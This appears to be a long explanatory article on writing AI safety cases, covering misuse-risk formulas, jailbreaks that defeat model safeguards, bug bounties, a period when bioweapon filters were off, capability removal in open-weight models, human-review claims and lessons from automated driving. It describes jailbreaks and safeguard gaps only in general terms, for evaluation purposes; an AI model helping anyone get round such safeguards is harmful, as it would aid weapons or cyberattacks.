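The risk also depends on whether attackers succeed independently of one another. If their successes merely tend to fall in the same years, the yearly average does not change, though the worst year gets worse. But if attackers share what they learn, one person's discovery raises the others' chances of success, and the average rises too. A first attack could also lower the average by prompting governments and companies to tighten security.

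The order of requests can bias the estimate in either direction. An attacker who cannot get one answer may abandon a project that depends on it, in which case the formula underestimates the safeguards. If the attacker finds that answer elsewhere, the testers' results may overstate how long the safeguards delay the project. Letting testers choose their own order makes the test easier for them, which helps offset this overestimate.

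Persistence is the hardest to check. Experts can study past attempts, but large attacks are rare, and people who gave up early may have left no trace. A developer can assume that attackers are very persistent, but this caution quickly uses up the safety margin. In the example, raising the estimated number of attempts by just over 11% would be enough to exceed the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly conservative evaluation would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. They call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having none. If a safety case claims that 10% of attackers persist for a year, a reviewer can dispute that figure and work out how much it matters, which isn't possible if the case says only that attackers will be deterred.

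### When a month is too slow

Safeguards can weaken after release, because far more people look for ways around them than during testing. The imagined developer therefore keeps its testers working for as long as the assistant is in use. If they find that risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a new jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless, to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

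The argument depends on that delay. If risk in the invented example jumped immediately to the level without safeguards, one month would add about $3 million to the year's expected damage and push the total over the threshold. The month also has to include the time needed to notice the problem. If detection took two months and the repair took another, the three-month margin would be used up.

The one-month period is a placeholder, and developers have to choose their own. A month is too long for harm that someone can cause within days. For instance, a person using an agent to break into a company's network might finish before the agent's developer learned of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem, and consider this kind of safety case hard to justify when a few requests can do serious harm. Their simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change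 how many people attempt an attack, which is optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

### What developers have assumed about attackers

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that an attacker may put in much more effort than the company's own testers. To compensate, they would give testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weakened safeguards to attack. They do not say how large an advantage would be enough. They also acknowledge that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

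In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected that non-experts trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about jailbreaks that work on many different requests without making the answers worse. This timescale resembles the two-week minimum in the example safety case and supports the same argument that a developer has time to react.

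Anthropic also considered the case where its assumption is wrong and an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and need no further help. It said it could not be confident either way, and that its safeguards would still reduce risk in that case, but with less certainty. Reviewers need this kind of statement to know which conclusion to revisit if the assumption is false.

The February report also described a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that works broadly, with more than 100 people taking part each month. The maximum bounty is more than the entire budget of a novice in the example safety case, so someone who wanted to sell a jailbreak would usually earn more by reporting it. But a government could offer more than the bounty, and the bounty doesn't address people who publish jailbreaks for free. The participants worked on only eight harmful questions, so Anthropic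 would need other evidence that these represented everything an attacker might ask.

In May 2025, Anthropic said that monitoring conversations after the fact could measure how often people found jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had given this lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. It still paid contractors to search for jailbreaks on hidden parts of the internet. But a developer that follows the example safety case needs a continuous estimate of risk, so dropping one source of data makes the others more important.

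Some of the attackers Anthropic has caught were not novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hostile operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the malicious users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that several cases involved scientific researchers. WDBO describes the biological cases more cautiously, as attempts at research that could have led to weapons.

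A safety case that considers only novices still needs evidence that experts do not gain dangerous help from the model, because a trained researcher may need fewer answers than a novice and make better use of each one. A company also cannot tell from the misuse it detected how many attackers it missed.

### Identity checks, bans and exemptions

A ban deters an attacker only if getting a new account is slow or expensive. In an article about companies allegedly copying Anthropic's models, Forkast mentions accusations by Anthropic involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An organisation able to open thousands of accounts is very different from a novice with $30,000, so if the accusations are right, a time penalty measured for novices would greatly overstate how long a ban would delay such an organisation.

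Strict checks can also hinder legitimate work. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a developer blocks for everyone else, so Anthropic vets some customers and exempts them from its biological and chemical filters. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given exemptions at large organisations to individual employees rather than to the whole organisation. For these users, the safety case depends on the vetting and on the employer's control of its staff.

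Anthropic later found a much larger group whose access it had not considered. In August 2026, it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

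The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody could spot an attack as it happened. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or authorised safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning malicious use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

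In the example safety case, this would have undermined the claim that the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support that claim partly by arguing that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them, but at Anthropic safeguards were missing without an outsider removing them. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and for evidence that the safeguards are running on each one.

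### Removing the capability

If a model cannot help an attacker, its developer does not need to predict how long attackers will persist. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists this as an alternative to arguing about safeguards. A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model, or leave out the training material that would teach it.

The Chinese company Moonshot took the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it launched the model in October 2026, it planned to let anyone download the weights (the files needed to run it) by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

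| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so Moonshot AI could not use this result to argue that the model is unable to help attackers. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and leaving material out of that training would not remove what K3 had already learned.

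Attack and defence also require overlapping knowledge. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it, and a model may learn some of the same skills from general programming practice. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave open how well filtering training data works. They think current methods of erasing knowledge after training are fragile, and Shah and colleagues add that erasing a capability may damage too many beneficial uses.

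The developer of a downloadable model, though, has few other options. It cannot ban someone who runs the model on their own computer, screen that person's requests, or restrict access within a month. As Constantin points out, nobody can recall the files once people have downloaded them. British and American government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A safety case for such a model has to assume from the start that attackers will use all of its capabilities.

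Moonshot said it made the cuts so that its release would not extend what freely available models can do. A downloadable model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could already get a stronger model elsewhere. If the risk formula counted DeepSeek's model as part of the world without Kimi, Kimi's uplift would look small. But if every developer counts the others' models this way, each can report a small uplift while the total risk grows. In February 2026, Anthropic therefore assessed both the risk its own models added and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices.

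## Writing claims about users into an AI safety case

A reviewer can dispute each number in the risk formula for attackers separately, but a safety case may deal with ordinary users in a single sentence, such as "a human reviews every action the agent proposes". Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent proposes payments to suppliers, and an employee approves or rejects each one. The sentence would be true even if the employee approved every wrong payment, because it is only about whether the review happens.

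A testable claim about users needs a result, a number and a time period, such as "Throughout the first year, employees stop at least 90% of the wrong payments that the agent proposes." The developer can then work out what would have to be true for employees to do this.

### Breaking the claim into parts

| Condition | Evidence for it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sees what matters | For a sample of known wrong payments, a check that the approval screen displayed the detail that gave the error away | The screen displays only the agent's summary, which repeats the agent's error |
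| The employee has time | Time per payment on the busiest days, compared with the time employees needed in tests | At the end of the month, employees spend 5 seconds on a check that takes 40 |
| The employee can tell a wrong payment from a right one | Planted errors of the kinds this agent makes, mixed with correct payments | Employees notice wrong amounts but miss changed bank details |
| The employee has the authority to stop it | Records of what happened after each rejection | Managers reversed most rejections because suppliers complained |
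| The employee keeps this up for months | Catch rates for employees with one month and six months of experience | After six months, employees catch fewer than 90% |

Evidence for each condition separately does not establish how many wrong payments employees will stop. If each of the first four conditions held for 95% of wrong payments, employees could stop anywhere from 80% to 95% of them, depending on whether the conditions fail on the same payments or on different ones. So the company also has to plant errors and count how many get through the whole approval step. Checking each condition separately helps it find out why errors got through and which evidence it must renew after a change. For example, if approvals move from a desktop screen to a phone, the company has to check again what employees can see.

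The five conditions also don't guarantee that an employee can stop a payment. The payment may never reach the employee, perhaps because the agent has a company card on file or a colleague has written a script that approves everything. Even if the employee rejects it, the bank may have already sent the money. The safety case must also claim that every payment waits for an employee's decision and that a rejection stops it.

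*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "side-claim" for a statement that connects smaller claims to the larger claim they support. In its example, a developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline. Time limits for the individual steps support this claim only if no time passes between steps. Writing that condition down as a side-claim lets a reviewer check it.

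### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. One notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN. The table follows the short definitions in Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software manual, and applies them to the purchasing agent.

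| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Employees stop at least 90% of wrong payments |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each condition of a successful check |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of the planted-error test |
| Context | Background information | The agent's version and the list of approvers |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the test used these kinds of error |
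| Assumption | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | Employees read each request |

According to fortiss, a German research institute, an assumption in a GSN diagram is an oval marked with the letter A. A reviewer can find the declared user assumptions by looking for these ovals, but the author doesn't have to give evidence for them. If the author redraws "employees read each request" as a goal, the diagram is visibly incomplete until someone supplies the evidence.

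OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3*, a related notation, makes finer distinctions. It has separate marks for claims that the author assumes without support, claims that need more support, and claims that the author declares axiomatically true. A company that has tested its employees for one month but not for six could mark its claim as needing more support.

Neither notation prevents an author from putting an assumption in the wrong box. An author could easily record "Approvers are finance staff who check every payment" as context. Anyone can look up whether the approvers are finance staff, but the claim that they check every payment is an assumption about users, and the whole argument depends on it.

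### A pattern for shared control

An argument pattern is a diagram with blanks for a particular product. Monkhouse designed one for cars in which the driver and the automation share control. Its top goal is that sharing control does not cause accidents, and three further goals support it:

1. Analysts have identified the unsafe actions that shared control can produce, and the scenarios in which they lead to harm.
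2. The safety requirements deal with all of them.
3. Tests show that the car behaves safely in those scenarios.

The analysis starts with a list of driving tasks. For each task, engineers record who performs it, who monitors it and who keeps the car safe in the meantime. They then look at the tasks together, because two reasonable actions can conflict. For example, the car may keep steering towards the centre of its lane while the driver tries to steer around something that has fallen off the vehicle ahead.

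Monkhouse sorts the resulting scenarios into four types, which also fit the purchasing agent:

| What goes wrong | In a car | With a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control or feedback | Sunlight washes out the warning to take over | The screen leaves out a change of bank account |
| Execution of a correct action | The driver brakes, but the car does not slow as it should | The employee clicks "reject", but the payment goes out |
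| Understanding of the event | A driver who has never had a request to take over is startled and reacts late | The employee mistakes a fraudulent invoice for a routine one |
| Choice of response | The driver takes too long to decide between braking and changing lanes | The employee notices a mismatch but approves, meaning to ask the supplier later |

A test in which employees only label payments as right or wrong would cover just the third row. The other three depend on the software, the company's procedures and what employees do once they have noticed a problem.

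Monkhouse tried part of the method with engineers at Oxbotica, a self-driving software company. The engineers each filled in the table of responsibilities for the same system, and their answers differed. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. Either way, an AI developer and its customer could use the same exercise to find checks that nobody is doing, such as when the developer writes that the customer checks bank details and the customer writes that the agent does.

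The pattern is a proof of concept. Monkhouse applied it to a Level 3 lane-keeping system but left test evidence out of scope, so the research does not show that the third goal can be met. A comparison with Becker and colleagues' earlier analysis of lane centring found that the two identified different hazards, but could not establish why. The pattern organises an argument about shared control, but there is little evidence yet that using it reveals dangers other methods miss.

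### What UL 4600 asks about people

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, most of it is a long list of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black road.

The third edition, from UL (2023), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, whereas ISO 21448 leaves out deliberate violations. The safety case has to consider what passengers, pedestrians, cargo handlers and mechanics might do or fail to do, including malicious physical acts.

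A maker may exclude a situation from the intended use, but must then argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk. If a vehicle is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case must still cover unexpected snow. The maker might argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable. By the same rule, a developer that excluded medical advice would have to explain what its chatbot does when someone asks for a dose anyway, how often people ask, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

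UL also gives credit for training and licences only as far as the qualification provides objective evidence of what a person can do. A certificate for attending an hour-long slide presentation on automation bias would justify very little credit for an employee's approval step.

UL 4600 assumes that a vehicle operates without a human supervisor, so it does not tell a maker how to justify relying on one. If a vehicle is designed to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether it gives the full ten seconds, but not whether that is enough time for the driver. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the standard covers only those Level 3 functions that do not involve the driver. An AI developer can borrow UL 4600's rules on misuse and exclusions, but would need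 other evidence that people can supervise an agent.

### Looking for reasons the claim is false

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, each of which could undermine the company's claim about its employees:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An audit finds that employees approved half of last quarter's wrong payments.
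- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The employees had learned which payments were planted.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. Employees did catch the planted errors, but those were typing mistakes, and the agent's own errors look plausible.

In Assurance 2.0, the method they use, a doubt (or "defeater") that nobody has confirmed or refuted leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, "unsupported". An open question about tired employees would therefore leave the safety case's top claim unsupported. Their cyberattack example includes a defeater of this kind, evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, even though it had worked in a test.

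They also provide a checklist of possible defeaters, written for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Its categories are faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive bias. Several of its questions are just as useful for human review:

| Item on the checklist | What it might uncover about human review |
|---|---|
| Circularity | The company counts every approved payment as correct when it calculates how many errors employees catch |
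| Equivocation | "Reviewed" means "compared with the invoice" in the claim and "clicked approve" in the data |
| Interaction between safety cases | The developer counts on the bank to stop unusual payments, and the bank counts on the company's approval |
| Confirmation bias | The test contains only errors that are easy to spot |
| Unforeseen ripple effects | A faster agent doubles the number of requests per employee |

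The people who wrote a safety case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to answer such questions. Barrett and colleagues recommend internal challengers whose job is to find flaws, followed by outside reviewers. They cite an outside review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which two people each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. The review found undefined terms, missing side-claims and defeaters that DeepMind had left unresolved.

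Small doubts about separate claims add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five conditions for human review, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 77% sure that all five hold. These percentages describe confidence in the claims, not the share of errors that employees catch. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case would require 99.3% confidence in each part.

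They admit that such figures are hard to defend. In interviews they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. The calculation is more useful for comparing doubts than for producing a final percentage. A company that is 99% sure its employees see the right details but only 60% sure they stay alert should spend its next month of testing on alertness.

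### Do AI safety cases deserve the name?

Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that attach evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Their example is a published template for arguing that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The template places evidence directly under the claim that the model "poses no risk" of new kinds of attack. A claim about users can have the same fault. A developer might cite a test in which paid testers rejected 95% of dangerous commands, but it still has to argue that its customers' employees resemble those testers and will face similar commands.

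They also argue that AI developers cannot appeal to the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power if they leave out the methods used there, such as starting the safety case during design. An early start matters particularly for human review, because a developer that waits until just before release to test approvals has already decided who writes the on-screen summary and how many requests the agent makes. Those decisions largely determine whether an employee can review the requests properly.

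Other work partly answers the first complaint. A year before the criticism appeared, Barrett and colleagues expanded the same claim about new cyberattacks into smaller claims, side-claims and defeaters, though they presented this as an illustration and not as a strong argument. Clymer and colleagues likewise break a broad claim into smaller, testable ones, and their imagined developer keeps testing after release. Feakins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the testing methods in this literature are rigorous, and think they could form part of a proper safety case.

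Feakins and colleagues discuss criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that writing a safety case has bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is the ideal, but a company can still be tempted to look for evidence on one side only. It can reduce the temptation by writing down before the test which result would make it withdraw the claim, because if it decided afterwards, it could make almost any catch rate look adequate.

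### How far the lessons from cars carry over

Drivers need a licence, while anyone with an internet connection can use a public chatbot. But a driving licence is little evidence that someone can supervise a car that drives itself. The trained Volvo volunteers who hit an obstacle were presumably all licensed. A business that deploys an agent can also choose, train and test the people who approve its actions, so the lack of a licence matters most for products open to everyone.

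A greater difference is that drivers share the danger. A driver who misses an obstacle may be hurt, while an employee who approves a wrong payment loses no money. If people who could be killed still stop paying attention, a developer has little reason to expect more attention from people who risk nothing. Cars can also create hazards without crashing. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that obstructed emergency crews, sometimes because they had stopped to avoid a collision.

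Roads also limit what a car will meet, but less than they seem to. UL 4600 gives the example of a self-driving car looking for a parking space in an open field with cows and hay bales. In slides on safety cases, Koopman (2024) asks who or what enforces a system's operating limits, and what happens if nobody can fully know its environment. The developer of a purchasing agent can answer both questions well if the software restricts the agent to approved suppliers and a maximum amount. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't, and so cannot list the situations in which users will have to catch its errors.

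AI developers have an advantage in what they can observe and how fast they can respond. They can log every approval, plant errors during ordinary work to test whether users catch them, and change a hosted product for all its users within hours. Carmakers can also update software remotely, but they cannot safely plant obstacles on public roads to test whether drivers brake. AI developers lose much of this advantage when people download the model or businesses keep their own records.

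Frequent model updates can also make evidence obsolete. Suppose the company processes 10,000 payments a month and plants one error in every 500. Collecting the 29 consecutive catches that support a 90% claim would take about six weeks. If the developer updates the model every month, each result would be partly about a version no longer in use. Evidence about six months of vigilance would come mostly from old versions. The company could plant more errors, or the developer could update the model less often, but a half-yearly test cannot provide current evidence for a model that changes every month.

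### Should users earn any credit?

The best argument for crediting human behavior in a safety case starts with the fact that no design removes people altogether. Even under UL 4600, a standard written for vehicles without drivers, a safety case should identify what people contribute, for example through inspections. If a second model replaces the employee who approves payments, someone still has to maintain the list of approved suppliers and respond to alarms. A developer that assumed everyone would always do the worst thing could release almost no products, even ones that make people safer. And if safety cases gave no credit for good supervision, a company would have less reason to pay for a clear approval screen or enough staff to use it.

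However, the developer chooses the assumption, benefits from an optimistic one, and often does not control the people it describes. When someone misses an error, there may be no record of it, so a false assumption can go unnoticed for years. The evidence also gives little reason for optimism. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers rejected a dangerous command. A sceptic can accept that people will sometimes prevent harm but still require the safety case to succeed without them, treating whatever they catch as an extra margin. The developer would then have no reason to exaggerate how vigilant they are.

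The first argument shows that safety cases will always depend on people for something, but it does not justify any particular number. The second justifies starting from zero, but it is weaker once someone has measured what these people do with this product. An employer whose staff caught 29 planted errors in a row can claim a 90% catch rate for those staff and that version of the agent, as long as further tests support it. If the developer of a public chatbot cannot run such a test, it has to make its safety case without counting on users to notice errors.

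## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some errors get through even when a company has measured how many its users catch. The hospital accepts at most one dangerous error in 2,000 letters. If it sends 100,000 letters a year, this limit allows up to 50 that could seriously hurt a patient. Tests can show whether the hospital meets the limit, but not whether the limit is low enough.

### How car makers set the limit

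Car standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable risk", which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit, and what society accepts can change. For example, few people today would accept a new car without seat belts.

A maker has to turn this idea into an acceptance criterion, which states the highest residual risk at which it may release the car. It might use traffic statistics to set a maximum accident rate per kilometre. It might also compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. This comparison relies on an assumption about users, because it works only if drivers respond to the car's error as they do to the wind.

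Several principles can help a maker choose its criterion:

- **As low as reasonably practicable.** Under this principle from British safety law, a maker keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If the hospital could cheaply copy doses from the prescribing record, it would have to do so even if its letters already met the limit.
- **No worse than existing systems.** Railway engineers use this principle to require that a new system be at least as safe as a comparable one already in service.
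- **A positive risk balance.** Automated driving has to cause less harm than human driving. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a paper from 11 car and technology companies, use the average human driver as the comparison.

### When bystanders bear the risk

These principles can give different answers when one group gains safety and another loses it. Suppose 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die on a city's roads each year. Automated cars would cut deaths in cars to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30.

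| Principle | Would it permit the change? |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes, because total deaths fall from 100 to 70 |
| No worse than existing systems | Yes if the maker compares totals, no if it compares each group |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Only if no reasonably practicable measure would protect the pedestrians |
| Society's moral concepts | Probably not, if people think it unfair that pedestrians die so that people in cars are safer |

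In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They say makers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, citing a 2020 report for the European Commission that recommended that no category of road user face more harm than before. They also argue that a good average does not excuse negligence in a particular case. For example, a driver with a 40-year safe record is still liable for running a red light while drunk.

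British guidance tolerates less risk for people who did not choose it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggests an upper limit of one death a year per 1,000 workers in hazardous jobs, but one per 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. By that reasoning, the hospital should set a strict limit, because the doctor chooses to use the software and saves time, while the patient would take any wrong dose and may not know that software drafted the letter.

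### Choosing a fair comparison

To claim a positive risk balance, the hospital would need to know how often doctors make dangerous errors in letters they write themselves. If the rate is one in 1,000 letters, a limit of one in 2,000 would halve the risk, but if it is one in 5,000, the same limit would allow 2.5 times as many dangerous letters as before.

For cars, the comparison depends heavily on which roads the cars use, which is one of the problems with Tesla's crash figures. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest type.

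A second safety feature can also hide the harm that automation does. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that are safer than the average car only because they all have automatic emergency braking. If people drove the same cars themselves, they might crash even less. If the hospital introduced the language model and a dose checker together, it could similarly credit the model with the checker's benefit. It should compare letters drafted by the model with letters written by doctors, using the checker for both.

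It is also unclear how much safer than people a system should be. Some researchers would release automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting longer would mean more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite other research finding that the public might tolerate cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but might not broadly accept them until they are a hundred times as safe. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the comparison, arguing that human drivers set too low a standard.

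### How much testing a criterion requires

Once a maker has a criterion, it needs a validation target, ISO's term for a test result that would show the car meets that criterion. A typical target is a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Suppose dangerous events happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is:

e^(−rN)

That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. A maker that sees no events in *N* hours can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*N*.

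As adopted, the European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), gave an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To support that figure by testing alone, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night almost three and a half years. If one death occurred, the maker would need about 47 million hours in total.

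The hospital's criterion is much easier to test. For a limit of one in 2,000, specialists would have to check 6,000 letters that doctors had already signed and find no dangerous error. At two minutes a letter, that would take 200 hours. This tests the model and the doctors together, so the hospital would need separate figures for each only if it found errors and had to work out what to fix.

### Why the result expires when users change

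The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the rate depends on people. Suppose a Level 2 car steers dangerously once in 100,000 hours. In 30 million hours of testing, it would do so about 300 times. If no accident happened, drivers must have corrected the error every time, which supports the claim that they miss at most 1% of these errors.

If drivers later relax and miss 5%, accidents will happen once in 2 million hours, five times as often as the criterion allows, even though the car has not changed. The 30 million hours of data are still accurate, but they describe more careful drivers, and more hours from the same early period would have the same problem.

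The same problem arises if the maker sells the car to a different group of people, allows hands-free driving or updates the software. A maker should therefore record which drivers, software and conditions its test covered, and treat a change in any of them as a reason to test again.

### Removing the driver from the argument

A carmaker can avoid assumptions about drivers by building a car that drives itself. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

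This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it cannot improve its figures by blaming other drivers. According to Waymo (2026), the benefit extends to the most vulnerable road users, which matters for the argument about bystanders.

IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion using data from 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

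The average combines very different results from different cities. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Lewinsky describes Austin as the exception to the overall result. A company entering a new city therefore can't assume it will match its average there.

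The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. This answers part of Koopman and Widen's objection. But ordinary crash records also include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be a stricter benchmark.

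Waymo has used a benchmark for surface streets, which provides little evidence about freeways. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway routes to improve the cars' performance there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It had also paused service in Atlanta after cars ran into floodwater. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so a flood or a faulty update can affect many of them at once. The 3/*N* calculation assumes independent events and would underestimate that danger.

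Deaths are harder to assess than injuries because they are rarer. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 222 million miles without a death, or about 351 million with one death. Waymo has driven enough miles for this comparison to start to be meaningful, but those miles are spread across many software versions.

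A safety case for a driverless car still rests on some assumptions about people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager who opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists medical emergencies and assaults on board as hazards for passengers, and a human driver might have helped in either case. ISO 21448 also covers remote staff who assist a vehicle, and a maker that relies on them has to show that they respond correctly and in time.

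An AI developer could make a similar argument for an agent that works without human approval by comparing its errors with those of people doing the same job. The developer would need to count the tasks as well as the errors, as Waymo counts miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that other robotaxi companies do not voluntarily publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash.

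### Reporting after release

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a chapter on the operation phase, which begins when customers start using a function. It covers what makers should observe and how they should evaluate and resolve the problems they find. Regulators separately require makers to report certain crashes. The table compares the original UN Regulation 171 with the American rules for Level 2 systems, as described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

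| | UN Regulation 171 | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes covered | Someone needed medical assistance, or airbags or similar protection deployed | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| When the system was on | At the crash or in the 5 seconds before | At the crash or in the 30 seconds before |
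| First report | As soon as practical | Within 5 days |
| Distance driven with the system | Reported at least once a year | Not required |

The difference between a 5-second and a 30-second reporting window matters for assumptions about drivers. If a confused driver switches the system off ten seconds before a crash, the maker must report the crash in the United States but not under the UN rule. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover to manual control and for drivers who are mistaken about whether the system is on.

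The UN rule has the advantage that makers must report distance, so an authority can calculate crash rates. Makers must also report each year how often the car took over because the driver did not respond, and how much of the distance people drove with a set speed above the limit the car had detected. A rise in either would be a warning about how drivers behave, even if crashes stayed rare.

NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning tool for finding defects, not a way to compare technologies. It rejected requests to collect data on mileage and near misses because of the extra work for companies. In May 2026 it asked for approval to continue collecting reports for three years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expects about 3,700 reports of Level 2 crashes a year and uses them partly to judge whether makers have designed for foreseeable misuse.

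### Checking assumptions before anyone is hurt

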